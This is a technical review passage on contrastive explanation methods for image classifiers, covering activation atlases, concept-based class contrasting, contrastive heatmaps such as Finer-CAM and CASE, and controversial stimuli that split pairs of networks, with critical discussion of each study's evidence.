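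Leaving out the class name doesn't remove the generator's influence either. CLEAR's generator was trained on ImageNet, where spotted coats usually appear with a cheetah's dark facial stripes. Once the classifier's gradient has produced some spots, the generator may add the stripes even if the gradient doesn't favour them. The choice of region can also mislead. CLEAR edits only the 30 per cent of the image that a heatmap marks as most important for the target class, and copies the rest from the photograph. For similar classes, that region may cover features that the two cats share and miss a smaller feature that distinguishes them.

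Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch meaningful concepts on and off inside the diffusion model and then adjust the relevant parts of the image as little as possible. This makes a change easy to describe, but the method would suit two antelope classes only if the list of concepts already included what distinguishes them.

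Recent work also pays more attention to whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that faithfulness to the model's decisions should come before a plausible appearance. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: the image is realistic, similar images nearby also belong to the target class, and the change runs straight across the boundary between the classes. Nobody can check these conditions directly for photographs, so the paper retrains the model and counts how many of the edits also change the new model's prediction.

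This test is good at catching adversarial changes, which often depend on the exact weights of one network, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular classifier has learned. If the classifier has a quirk that the retrained one lacks, an image that accurately shows that quirk will fail the test. A generator that just produces a convincing impala will probably pass, whatever the original classifier used to tell impalas from hartebeests.

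## Finding what separates two classes inside the network

A counterfactual search finds the difference between two classes and visualises it in the same step, which makes it hard to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's. A researcher can also do this in two steps, first passing ordinary photographs through the network to find the activations that favour one class over the other, then turning those activations into pictures. The first step needs no image prior, though the second may.

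### Two classes in an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues took this approach with InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). In a convolutional layer, the responses of all the channels at one position form an activation vector with, for example, 512 entries. An activation atlas is a map of the vectors that ordinary photographs produce.

1. Pass a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each.
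2. Arrange the vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar vectors near each other.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors inside each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average and show it in its cell.

The search in the last step uses an objective that scores images higher for activating the channels both strongly and in the right proportions. Hamblin and colleagues later applied the same kind of objective to pairs of units.

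To link a vector $h$ to a class $c$, Carter and colleagues estimate how much the vector contributed to the class's logit:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h a_c$$

The dot product multiplies each entry of $h$ by the rate at which the logit rises with that entry. This estimate is reliable at the last hidden layer, where the logits depend linearly on the activations, but only approximate in earlier layers.

An atlas that compares two classes includes the vectors that contribute strongly to at least one of them. The horizontal position of each picture shows the difference between its vector's two contributions, $h \cdot \nabla_h (a_i - a_j)$, which estimates how much the vector adds to the margin between the classes. The layout algorithm t-SNE sets the vertical position. The atlas shows each feature in its own picture, at its own place on the horizontal axis, whereas contrastive activation maximisation would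 merge everything that raises the margin into one image.

In a middle layer, for example, windows, cranes and water all contribute to the "fireboat" logit. But windows contribute even more to the "streetcar" logit, so they count against "fireboat" in a choice between the two classes. Water and buildings in the background separate the two much better. Someone who looked only at the strongest features for "fireboat" could easily mistake windows for a distinctive feature of fireboats.

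### A baseball turns a whale into a shark

Carter and colleagues used these comparisons to find pictures that would mislead the network. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba diver side contained something round, shiny and metallic that also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network uses features of locomotives to detect air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one feature seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

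They then pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Covering part of the whale does not easily explain the shark label, since a baseball has no obvious connection with sharks apart from the shared feature.

The position on the horizontal axis also roughly indicated how well a patch would work. Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan", but closer to the centre than the features in the other examples. Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan was also less effective at lowering the score for "frying pan". Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

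In a larger test, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, or about half if they chose the best corner and size for each one. They also compared each patch with random noise, to check that it did more than hide evidence for the original class. However, they had chosen the patches by looking through the atlas, and they tested only one network. They also note that not every comparison reveals such a patch, so we can't infer much from the success rate about how often two classes differ in this way.

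In ordinary shark photographs the feature presumably responds to the mouth, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the network recognises sharks by looking for baseballs. The same feature responds to baseballs too, and the synthesised picture in the atlas can resemble either a mouth or a baseball. The test shows that the feature pushes the network towards "great white shark" even when there is no shark, but it doesn't show how much of the margin the feature supplies in an ordinary photograph.

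The atlas is also limited to activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging the vectors in a cell can hide differences among them. UMAP and t-SNE can give quite different layouts with different settings. This variation affects a two-class comparison less, because its horizontal axis comes directly from the contributions to the logits.

### Describing a class with four concepts

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, by Herdt and Otero Baguer, displays the features with crops of real photographs. It describes each class by four concepts, which are directions in the last convolutional layer of a network.

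To find the concepts for a single class, they collect about 500 photographs that the network assigns to it, including any it gets wrong. They multiply the activation vector at each position by its estimated contribution to the class's logit and discard the vectors whose contribution is negative. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to find four basis vectors whose sums approximate the remaining vectors. To display a basis vector, they cut every training photograph into nine pieces and search the resulting 11.5 million crops for those whose average activations point in the direction most similar to it.

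They checked each explanation by stacking the best crop for each of the four concepts into one picture. If the concepts capture what the network responds to, the network should assign this picture to the class. An ordinary ResNet50 did so for 99.6 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a stricter version, they left out every crop that the network already assigned to the class, and the test still succeeded for 91.1 per cent of classes.

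The gazelle is one of the failures. With all crops allowed, the network gave the stacked picture a gazelle probability of 1.0. Without the crops it already labelled "gazelle", the probability dropped to 0.05 and "impala" received 0.95. This is partly expected, because the best remaining matches for a gazelle's features probably come from photographs of other antelopes. It still shows that features can explain the network's "gazelle" label without explaining why the label isn't "impala". Herdt and Otero Baguer don't contrast the two antelopes, but they do contrast two breeds of dog.

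### Malamutes, huskies and grass

For the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, both thick-coated sled dogs, Herdt and Otero Baguer used a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The crops that explained each breed separately were mostly dog faces, and the two sets looked almost the same. When they passed the malamute crops through the network, it assigned a probability of only 0.26 to "malamute" and 0.42 to "husky".

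Their contrasting method replaces the contribution to one logit with a measure of how well an activation distinguishes the two breeds.

1. For each breed, collect the activation vectors at positions that contribute strongly to that breed's own logit. A position qualifies if its contribution is at least a quarter of the largest in the photograph.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the malamute vectors from the husky vectors.
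3. Calculate a score $z = w \cdot x + b$ for each vector $x$ from the malamute photographs, where $w$ and $b$ are the linear classifier's weights and bias and a positive score indicates a malamute.
4. Replace each vector with $\max(z, 0)\,x$. This removes vectors on the husky side and gives more weight to those far over on the malamute side.
5. Factorise the results into four concepts and search for matching crops as before.

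With the new crops, the network gave "malamute" a probability of 0.81. Only one of the four concepts showed a dog's head, and three showed grass. Herdt and Otero Baguer suggest that the network may have a bias, because a dog's breed does not depend on whether it stands on grass or snow.

The crops alone don't establish this, because the linear classifier may separate the two sets of activations using differences that don't affect the network's choice between the breeds. Suppose grass raises both logits equally but malamutes appear on grass more often. Grass positions could then pass the filter in step 1 and help the linear classifier, although they would contribute nothing to the margin. The network's own direction for the choice at this layer is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Comparing that direction with $w$ would show whether the linear classifier had found something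 the network uses.

### How much the grass patch shows

Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the bias by pasting a picture of grass into the lower right corner of 128 training photographs that the network had classified as huskies. They repeated the test with a black patch and with the top crop for each of the four malamute concepts. The table gives the average probabilities, and its last column divides the average husky probability by the average malamute probability. For a single image, this ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits, but a ratio of averages reflects that difference less precisely.

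| Patch | Husky | Malamute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 | 2.1 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 | 1.2 |
| Black | 0.143 | 0.071 | 2.0 |
| First concept | 0.176 | 0.127 | 1.4 |
| Second concept (a tail) | 0.162 | 0.155 | 1.0 |
| Third concept (a dog's head) | 0.444 | 0.325 | 1.4 |
| Fourth concept | 0.117 | 0.080 | 1.5 |

Covering part of the photograph explains some of the effect. The black patch lowered the husky probability by 0.022, nearly half of the 0.048 drop caused by grass. But the black patch also slightly lowered the malamute probability, whereas grass raised it. Compared with the black patch, grass lowered the husky probability by 0.026 and raised the malamute probability by 0.029.

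These results support the claim that grass shifts this network towards "malamute", at least a little. They don't show that grass usually determines which breed the network chooses, since "husky" stayed ahead on average after every patch. We also can't tell from the averages how many photographs changed class, because a large change in a few photographs could produce the same averages as a small change in all of them.

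The original husky probability of 0.165 is surprisingly low for photographs that the network had classified as huskies. A class can rank first with that probability if the rest is spread across the other 999 classes, but then the network was far from certain, and a small change could have an unusually large effect. Repeating the test on confident predictions would be useful.

The black patch is also a limited control. It has no texture or colour, so we can't tell whether grass itself matters or whether leaves, moss or a green carpet would have the same effect. Snow would be a good comparison, as would replacing the grass in malamute photographs. The tail crop changed the ratio more than plain grass did, which suggests that the dog's body matters too. The head crop is harder to interpret because it raised both probabilities, and "husky" by more in absolute terms, yet moved the ratio towards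 "malamute". Someone who looked only at the husky probability would have concluded that the crop showed a husky feature.

### Shifting the activations directly

In a separate test, Herdt and Otero Baguer left the pixels of a class B photograph unchanged and added a multiple of the linear classifier's direction to its activations. The network then finished its calculation from there. If the direction points from B to A, the network should classify the photograph as A. They ran the test on the ordinary ResNet50, starting from each of the 1,000 classes and shifting towards ten randomly chosen classes, and repeated this five times.

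Shifts at the last convolutional layer raised the average probability of class A from 0.000 to 0.995, while shifts at an earlier layer raised it to only 0.375. Both figures use the best of ten step sizes for each shift.

The result at the last layer is less impressive than it looks. The logits there depend linearly on the activations, so a step of size $t$ along a direction $n$ changes the logit of class $k$ by

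$$t\, w_k \cdot n$$

where $w_k$ is that class's weight vector. With a large enough step, the class with the largest $w_k \cdot n$ will receive nearly all the probability. A value of 0.995 therefore means that the direction favoured class A over nearly every other class, which is useful to know. But a large step may produce activations that no photograph can cause, including negative ones, which the network itself sets to zero at this layer. In the earlier layer, several further non-linear layers follow, and the probability of A fell again when the step was too large.

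Choosing the classes at random also makes the test easier, because most pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common. A direction can turn a teapot into a hartebeest without capturing anything as subtle as the difference between two dog breeds, so the average is weak evidence of how well the method works on easily confused classes.

### Synthesised images for two kinds of tumour

Herdt and Otero Baguer also synthesised images from a contrast between two similar classes, using a network that distinguishes 37 classes in microscope images of tissue. They compared basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, with trichoblastoma, a tumour that looks much like it. For each of six concepts, they searched the codes of a generator network for a matching image. This is closer to contrastive activation maximisation than the dog study is, although each search targeted one concept and did not suppress the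 other class.

The images synthesised for each tumour separately looked alike. After Herdt and Otero Baguer contrasted the two tumours, three of the six images for basal cell carcinoma differed from those for trichoblastoma. They used real image crops to interpret the differences. One concept appeared to show white gaps inside the tumour, and another the epidermis, the outermost layer of the skin. Both interpretations are plausible because gaps often separate basal cell carcinoma from the surrounding tissue, and it sometimes attaches to the epidermis, whereas trichoblastoma never does. However, they did not test these interpretations by adding or removing either feature.

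The shifting test gave a mixed result for this pair. Moving the activations towards basal cell carcinoma raised its score to 0.721 but left trichoblastoma's at 0.481. Moving them the other way gave trichoblastoma a score of 0.673 and reduced the carcinoma's to 0.017.

Crops and synthesised images helped in different ways. Several synthesised images for basal cell carcinoma showed the edge of a tumour facing a particular way, while the crops for the same concepts showed only patches of tumour, so a viewer with only the crops would probably have missed the importance of the edge. A crop of a dog's head is similarly ambiguous, because the concept might respond only to the eyes or nose. But the white gaps and the epidermis would have been hard to recognise without the crops.

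### Where in a photograph the margin arises

Heatmaps show only which parts of a single photograph favour a class over its rival. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts with the response maps of a late convolutional layer. It multiplies each channel's map by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that channel, sums the results and sets negative values to zero.

The blue grosbeak and the grandala are two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM highlights the body for either class, because the blue body raises both logits. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, replace the gradient of one logit with that of a weighted difference, so the weight of channel $k$ becomes

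$$\alpha_k = \alpha_k^{c} - \gamma\, \alpha_k^{d}$$

where $\alpha_k^{c}$ and $\alpha_k^{d}$ are its weights for the target and the rival, and $\gamma$ plays the part of $\lambda$ in contrastive activation maximisation. The heatmap then highlights the wings. The method needs only the rival's weights in the classifier and no photograph of the rival.

The features that distinguish a class can depend on which other class it is compared with. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. The three most similar classes also had yellow on their bodies, and comparing the siskin with each in turn highlighted the wing, the head and the back.

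By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average the comparisons with the three most similar classes. To test the heatmaps, they removed the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest values and measured how much further the target's probability fell than the rival's. The table shows this relative drop, where higher is better, for three collections of photographs, using a classifier built on CLIP.

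| Collection | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the measure gives an advantage to methods that compare the target with its closest rival. On Birds-525, comparing only with the second most probable class raised the relative drop to 0.198, while comparing only with the fourth gave 0.174, the same as no comparison. The two methods scored almost the same on a standard test that removes pixels in order of importance and tracks only the target's probability. Zhang and colleagues fairly argue that this test doesn't account for the rival. But the similar scores also mean that a heatmap that better shows what separates two classes isn't necessarily better at showing what supports the target class overall.

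The relative drop increased with the strength of the comparison, $\gamma$, until about 0.8 and then fell slightly, so subtracting the whole rival logit was not best by this measure. The supplement to *Finer-CAM* also reverses the comparison to find which parts of the target photograph resemble the rival. It reports that the method doesn't help when the classifier's prediction is wrong, or when the rival with the most similar logit doesn't look like the target.

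### Removing whatever the rivals share

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, let the gradients determine how much to subtract. They take the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, average the gradients of their logits, and remove the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction. If $g$ is the target's gradient and $\bar g$ is the average, the result is

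$$g - \frac{g \cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

With a single rival, this is a weighted difference whose $\lambda$ depends on the gradients' lengths and the angle between them. In the invented antelope classifier, the weights for body, face and horns were (4, 0, 2) for the impala and (4, 2, 0) for the hartebeest. The fraction is 16/20, or 0.8, and the remaining direction is (0.8, −1.6, 2). A small step in this direction raises the impala logit and leaves the hartebeest logit unchanged. Finer-CAM with $\gamma = 0.6$ and CASE with a fraction of 0.8 both keep part of the target's logit. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can therefore change either heatmap without changing any prediction.

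Williamson and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the class. For each correctly classified photograph, they made one heatmap for the most probable class and another for the second most probable, then measured the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in each. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, while CASE passed on all four networks.

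CASE easily achieves low overlap because it removes whatever the target class shares with its rivals. A method that highlighted random pixels would also achieve it. Two classes can also depend on the same part of a photograph, such as a dog's face, where the network might distinguish a malamute from a husky by different markings. In a more demanding test, which removes the highlighted pixels, CASE was no better than the other methods overall. On VGG-19, it lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, a method that uses no contrast.

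The choice of layer can matter as much as the method. When Williamson and colleagues switched to a layer nearer the output of DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM failed as well. Anyone who claims that two classes do or don't depend on the same region should therefore name the layer.

A heatmap also shows only which part of an image the network responds to. If it highlights a grosbeak's wing, the network may be responding to the wing's colour, its shape or the background at its edge. A synthesised image or a set of crops can suggest what the network is responding to there.

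### Naming a unit by what fails to activate it

Contrast can also clarify what a single unit responds to. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to spider webs. Nearly all the photographs that activate it most strongly also contain a spider, and methods that use only those photographs label it "spider" or "garden spider". One of the top photographs shows a web without a spider, but it is easy to overlook among the others.

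The method pairs each photograph that strongly activates a unit with the most similar photograph that activates it less than average. It measures similarity by comparing vectors that CLIP produces from the photographs. For one unit, the less-activating photographs showed spiders and insects but no webs, which suggests that the unit responds to webs.

They use this comparison twice. A model that can describe pictures in words receives both sets and suggests labels that fit only the first. Then a calculation chooses among the candidate labels. If $\phi^+$ is the CLIP vector of an activating photograph and $\phi^-$ that of its counterpart, both of length 1, the method computes

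$$\phi^+ - \gamma\,(\phi^+ \cdot \phi^-)\,\phi^-$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the same kind of projection as in CASE. It averages the results over the pairs, giving more weight to photographs with higher activations, and picks the label whose CLIP vector matches best.

To test a label, Bouanani and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate pictures of what it describes, then measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a percentage of the unit's maximum activation on real photographs. For 200 channels in a ResNet50, the average was 28.2 per cent with SemanticLens, the method they extend, and 34.4 per cent with the contrastive calculation. Adding the suggested labels to the list of candidates raised it to 41.2 per cent, which still leaves out much of what activates these units.

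Labels can also be judged by how well they predict a unit's activation across a range of real photographs. On this measure, a method called Linear Explanations did better without using contrast, with an average correlation of 0.276 against 0.242. Contrast seems to help most with identifying what produces a unit's highest activations.

Subtracting too much causes errors here as well. For one feature that responds to elephants, the similar photographs showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting the full projection removed most of what the elephant shared with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where the two sets had an average similarity of 0.96. With only diagnosis names as candidates, full subtraction gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.183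 for SemanticLens. Halving $\gamma$ and adding the suggested labels gave 0.253, the best result in that experiment.

The method could also help explain the malamute concepts that showed grass. Researchers could pair crops that strongly match one of these concepts with similar crops that don't. If many crops in the second group also showed grass, the concept must depend on something else, such as the dog's legs or tail.

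## Images on which two networks disagree

The units in a contrastive objective can also belong to different networks. A search can produce an image that raises the score for one class in the first classifier and for a different class in the second. Such an image, called a controversial stimulus, lies in a region where the two classifiers divide the classes differently. Researchers can show it to people to find out which classifier's label, if either, matches theirs.

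### Two objectives

One form gives each network its own target class. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities assigned by the two networks, the search maximises

$$\log p_1(A \mid x) + \log p_2(B \mid x)$$

The program sends a gradient back through each network to the shared image and adds the two. If both classes belonged to one network, the sum of their log probabilities would be highest when each had a probability of one half. With two networks, both probabilities can approach 1, because softmax only makes classes compete within the same network. The gradient of each log probability shrinks as the probability nears 1, so the network further from its target has more influence on the image.

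An alternative is to maximise the smaller of the two probabilities, which can select a different image. Suppose the targets have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.2 for one image and 0.4 each for another. The sum of logarithms is higher for the first image, since 0.99 × 0.2 is greater than 0.4 × 0.4, but the smaller probability is higher for the second.

The other form uses a single class $y$, which the search raises in the first network and lowers in the second:

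$$p_1(y \mid x) - p_2(y \mid x)$$

This difference approaches 1 when the first network gives the class a probability near 1 and the second gives it a probability near 0. It does not determine which label the second network assigns instead.

If two networks assign an image to mutually exclusive classes, at least one of them is wrong. Both are wrong if the image shows something else or nothing at all. This makes controversial images easier to interpret than adversarial examples, which depend on the assumption that a small change has not altered the true label. The search for a controversial image does not require the true label, and people can judge the image afterwards.

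The guarantee is strongest for single digits, because a written character is not usually both a 3 and a 7. But a photograph can contain both a lion and a race car, so two networks that choose different ImageNet labels may each be partly right. The single-class form has a similar weakness, since a softmax classifier may give a class a low probability just because another object in the picture is more prominent.

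### Handwritten digits and small photographs

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) introduced the method to compare networks as models of human vision. Accurate networks agree on most ordinary test images, so those images do little to show which network classifies as people do. An older technique, maximum differentiation competition, changed an image to raise or lower one model's response while holding the other's fixed. Golan and colleagues instead pushed the two models' responses in opposite directions and started from noise, so any recognisable shape in the final image had to come from the networks.

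They replaced softmax with a separate output for each class, so that a network could detect several classes in an image or none. With such outputs, a network might detect a 3 and a 7 at once, so the score also has to require each network to reject the other's target:

$$\min\{p_1(A),\ 1-p_1(B),\ p_2(B),\ 1-p_2(A)\}$$

The search used a smoothed minimum of the four corresponding logits, with a minus sign on the two that should be low. Adding the four terms instead would have given an objective equal to the margin between A and B in the first network minus the same margin in the second, which is contrastive activation maximisation applied to both networks with opposite signs.

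The search can fail. If two networks assign exactly the same images to the two classes, no controversial image exists. Golan and colleagues made up to five attempts for each combination and discarded images that scored below 0.75.

The first experiment compared nine networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the second compared seven trained on CIFAR-10. For each pair of networks, the 20 images with the highest total score were selected, with every class used equally often. In the first experiment, thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, judging how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. In the second, two groups of thirty people rated separate batches, each containing 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs.

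The table shows the average correlation between people's ratings and the outputs of six of the networks.

| Network | Controversial images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: small VGG | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
| Digits: adversarially trained | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Digits: ABS | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Photographs: VGG-16 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Photographs: adversarially trained | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
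| Photographs: JEM-20 | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |

ABS and JEM-20 predicted people's judgments best overall. ABS (Analysis by Synthesis) contains a separate model of what each digit looks like and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. JEM-20 learns to classify photographs and, at the same time, to assign high probability to realistic images. It estimates an image's probability from the sum of the exponentiated logits, as Srinivas and Fleuret do.

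However, the overall ranking depends on the mix of images. About 88 per cent of the images in each experiment were controversial, and the small VGG did much better than ABS on ordinary digits alone. JEM-20's lead over the adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant on the controversial photographs alone, so much of its overall advantage came from the ordinary ones. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of other people did.

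When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, the search often produced images that people could not recognise. One network would confidently detect a 3 and the other a 7 in a pattern that resembled neither. Golan and colleagues treat such images as evidence against both networks. A small VGG still detected digits in unrecognisable images even after they trained it on a collection that was four-fifths non-digits, including letters and scrambled digits.

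Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label images correctly even when they have been altered to mislead it, helped somewhat. Some images made with these networks contained traces of digits, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But when both networks were adversarially trained, the images were often still unrecognisable, according to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

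People's ratings of unrecognisable images are hard to interpret. In pilot runs for the CIFAR-10 experiment, a few participants rated every synthesised image zero for all ten classes. Golan and colleagues then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class, and asked them to give at least 25 per cent to any class the image reminded them of. Some of the ratings may therefore reflect the instructions rather than anything people would have noticed unprompted.

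*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images of digits on which two networks disagree, for example about whether a digit is a 3 or a 7, and collects them in a dataset called variMNIST. It then adjusts the networks to match human perception more closely and generates further images designed to shift people's decisions.

### Four robust networks and sixty people

Reznik and colleagues wanted images that people could classify, so they searched the images that BigGAN, a generator network trained on ImageNet, can produce. A classifier learns to distinguish classes from one another, not from meaningless patterns, so its response to a meaningless pattern is only indirect evidence about the boundary between two classes.

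The comparison covered four ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two of them transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained on images in which each colour value could be changed by up to 4/255 of the brightness range.

1. Choose two networks and give each a different target class.
2. Draw 22 codes from a bell-shaped distribution. Each code has 128 numbers for the generator's noise input and two that control how it mixes the target classes.
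3. Generate an image from each code and score it with the sum of the two log-probabilities.
4. Move and reshape the distribution to favour the codes that scored well.
5. Repeat from step 2 for at most 500 rounds, then generate the final image from the centre of the distribution.

This procedure, called CMA-ES, needs only the networks' outputs and no gradients, so it would also work on a classifier available only through an online service, provided the service returns probabilities. Because the search doesn't use gradients, a network also cannot do well in the comparison merely because its gradients are too uninformative to follow.

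The eight classes were four animals (golden retriever, lion, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, container ship and military plane). These give 56 ordered pairs of targets, which Reznik and colleagues combined with all six pairs of networks. They ran each combination eight times and kept the three images with the highest minimum target probability, for a total of 1,008 images. A few combinations needed extra runs to find three images on which each network preferred its own target to the other's.

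In the most controversial examples, the networks gave their own targets an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two target classes. This figure leaves out the other 998 classes, so a network's target was not necessarily its top label.

Sixty-four people took part, but four failed the quality checks. Ten of the remaining sixty judged each image. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each network's preference matched a person's choice on the images made to target that network.

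| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

None of these figures differs significantly from chance. On the same images, a participant's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine between 85.0 and 86.8 per cent of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous to classify.

The average score across the four networks had to be about 50 per cent, because every choice a person makes agrees with one of the two networks being compared and contradicts the other. The real participants could still have favoured one network, but none stood out. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed each network in turn, with a realistic amount of variation. The network that the simulated participants followed scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent on its own targeted images, which would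 leave the other three with an average of about 38 per cent.

The networks did no better on the images that people found clearest. When all ten people made the same choice, the networks' agreement with them ranged from 45.3 to 54.5 per cent. When participants said they were certain, it ranged from 48.0 to 52.6 per cent, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched theirs more than 92 per cent of the time.

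A finer measure, which accounts for the margin between the two logits and each person's confidence, showed slightly more correspondence between networks and people. On its scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both significantly above zero, but neither transformer's score was. The differences between the networks were not significant, so this is weak evidence that convolutional networks match people more closely than transformers do.

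### Networks that the search did not target

Each of the four networks agreed with people between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent of the time on images made for pairs of the other three, more often than on images that targeted it. Much of each network's failure on targeted images must therefore be specific to that network. A network can look much more human-like when researchers test it only on images made to divide other networks.

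Reznik and colleagues also tested all 1,008 images on 17 more adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make or choose the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 per cent and averaged 67.3 per cent. Two participants who judged the same image agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. Agreement between two people is a fairer comparison for a single network than the majority vote, because a majority evens out individual quirks.

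Across the 17 networks, accuracy under attack was not significantly related to agreement with people. With so few networks, a moderate relationship could have been missed, but there is no sign here that stronger adversarial training alone will close the gap between networks and people. Training a network both to model images and to label them might help, as it seemed to for digits and small photographs, though Reznik and colleagues note that this has not been tested at the scale of ImageNet.

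### How the choice of images affects the figures

Reznik and colleagues searched for images that split the networks and kept the most extreme ones, so the agreement of about 50 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary pictures. Each of the four targeted networks correctly labels between 71 and 80 per cent of a sample of ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes. The results show that images that split the networks exist for every pair of networks and every pair of the eight classes, but they do not show how common such images are.

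The selection may also contribute to the gap for the 17 untargeted networks. Many of them are similar in design to the networks used to make the images, so they may share some of their errors. The search was for images that divide networks, and nobody could run a similar search for images that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have hidden weaknesses. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time on these images, about as often as they agreed with people.

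The choice of classes matters more for confusable pairs. The eight classes are mostly unlike one another, and even the closest pair, perhaps the golden retriever and the lion, is easy to tell apart. An image halfway between a lion and a race car is far from any training photograph, so neither ordinary nor adversarial training constrains the boundary there very much. Photographs of impalas and hartebeests are probably much closer to the boundary between those classes, so training may constrain it more tightly and the two networks may disagree less extremely.

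Repeating the experiment with the two antelopes would raise a further problem, because most participants could not reliably name either animal. Their choices might be close to guesses, and it would be unfair to expect a network to predict them. The study would need participants who know the animals or have first practised on labelled photographs. It would also help to allow the answer "neither", since the original experiment forced a choice between the two labels.

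### Raising a class in one network and lowering it in another

Augustin and colleagues use the single-class objective in *DiG-IN*. They start with an image that Stable Diffusion generates from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. They then adjust the diffusion model's inputs for 15 steps, using the same kind of guidance as in their counterfactuals.

In one comparison, the search altered images to raise a class's activation in an adversarially trained vision transformer and lower it in a standard one of the same size. Both networks usually classified the starting images correctly. The search kept the shapes of the objects but gave them smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. The standard network's confidence in the class fell to zero, while that of the adversarially trained network rose. Reversing the objective produced richer textures and changed the shapes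 considerably.

These results fit earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape than standard ones do. The objects still belonged to their original class, so the standard network was wrong about the smooth images. But changes that people hardly notice can easily lower a standard network's confidence in a class, and the diffusion model may not have prevented all such changes. To test how much the texture itself matters, one could smooth the surfaces in ordinary photographs, without any search, and compare how much each network's confidence drops.

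Augustin and colleagues also compared ViT-B, a standard transformer, with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network. One search for "goblet" produced an image of empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt-B labelled "goblet" and ViT-B labelled "red wine". They consider both labels wrong because the image contained no object from the ImageNet list. In the search for "tabby cat", only ViT-B gave that label to a close-up of a face with large green eyes, and only ConvNeXt-B gave it to a more distant view without eyes. These examples suggest differences worth testing, but a few images can't establish that either network generally relies on a cat's eyes.

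The clearest errors came from a CLIP classifier, which compares an image with the text of each class name and was not trained on ImageNet labels. Raising a class's activation in CLIP while lowering it in ConvNeXt-B produced pictures that matched only part of the class name or combined its words in the wrong way. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It also labelled a picture of the words "space bar" in front of outer space as the keyboard key. The same errors appeared when a ViT-B replaced ConvNeXt-B, so they aren't specific to ConvNeXt-B.

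To check that the errors weren't limited to synthesised images, Augustin and colleagues searched for similar photographs in LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. They found examples of all four errors, including many for bridges and spoons but only a few for "space bar". ConvNeXt-B also labelled some waffles "waffle iron" with high confidence, so the two networks partly share that error. The search tool used CLIP to match photographs to phrases such as "an image of an arch bridge", and may have favoured pictures that CLIP would get wrong, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how often the errors occur.

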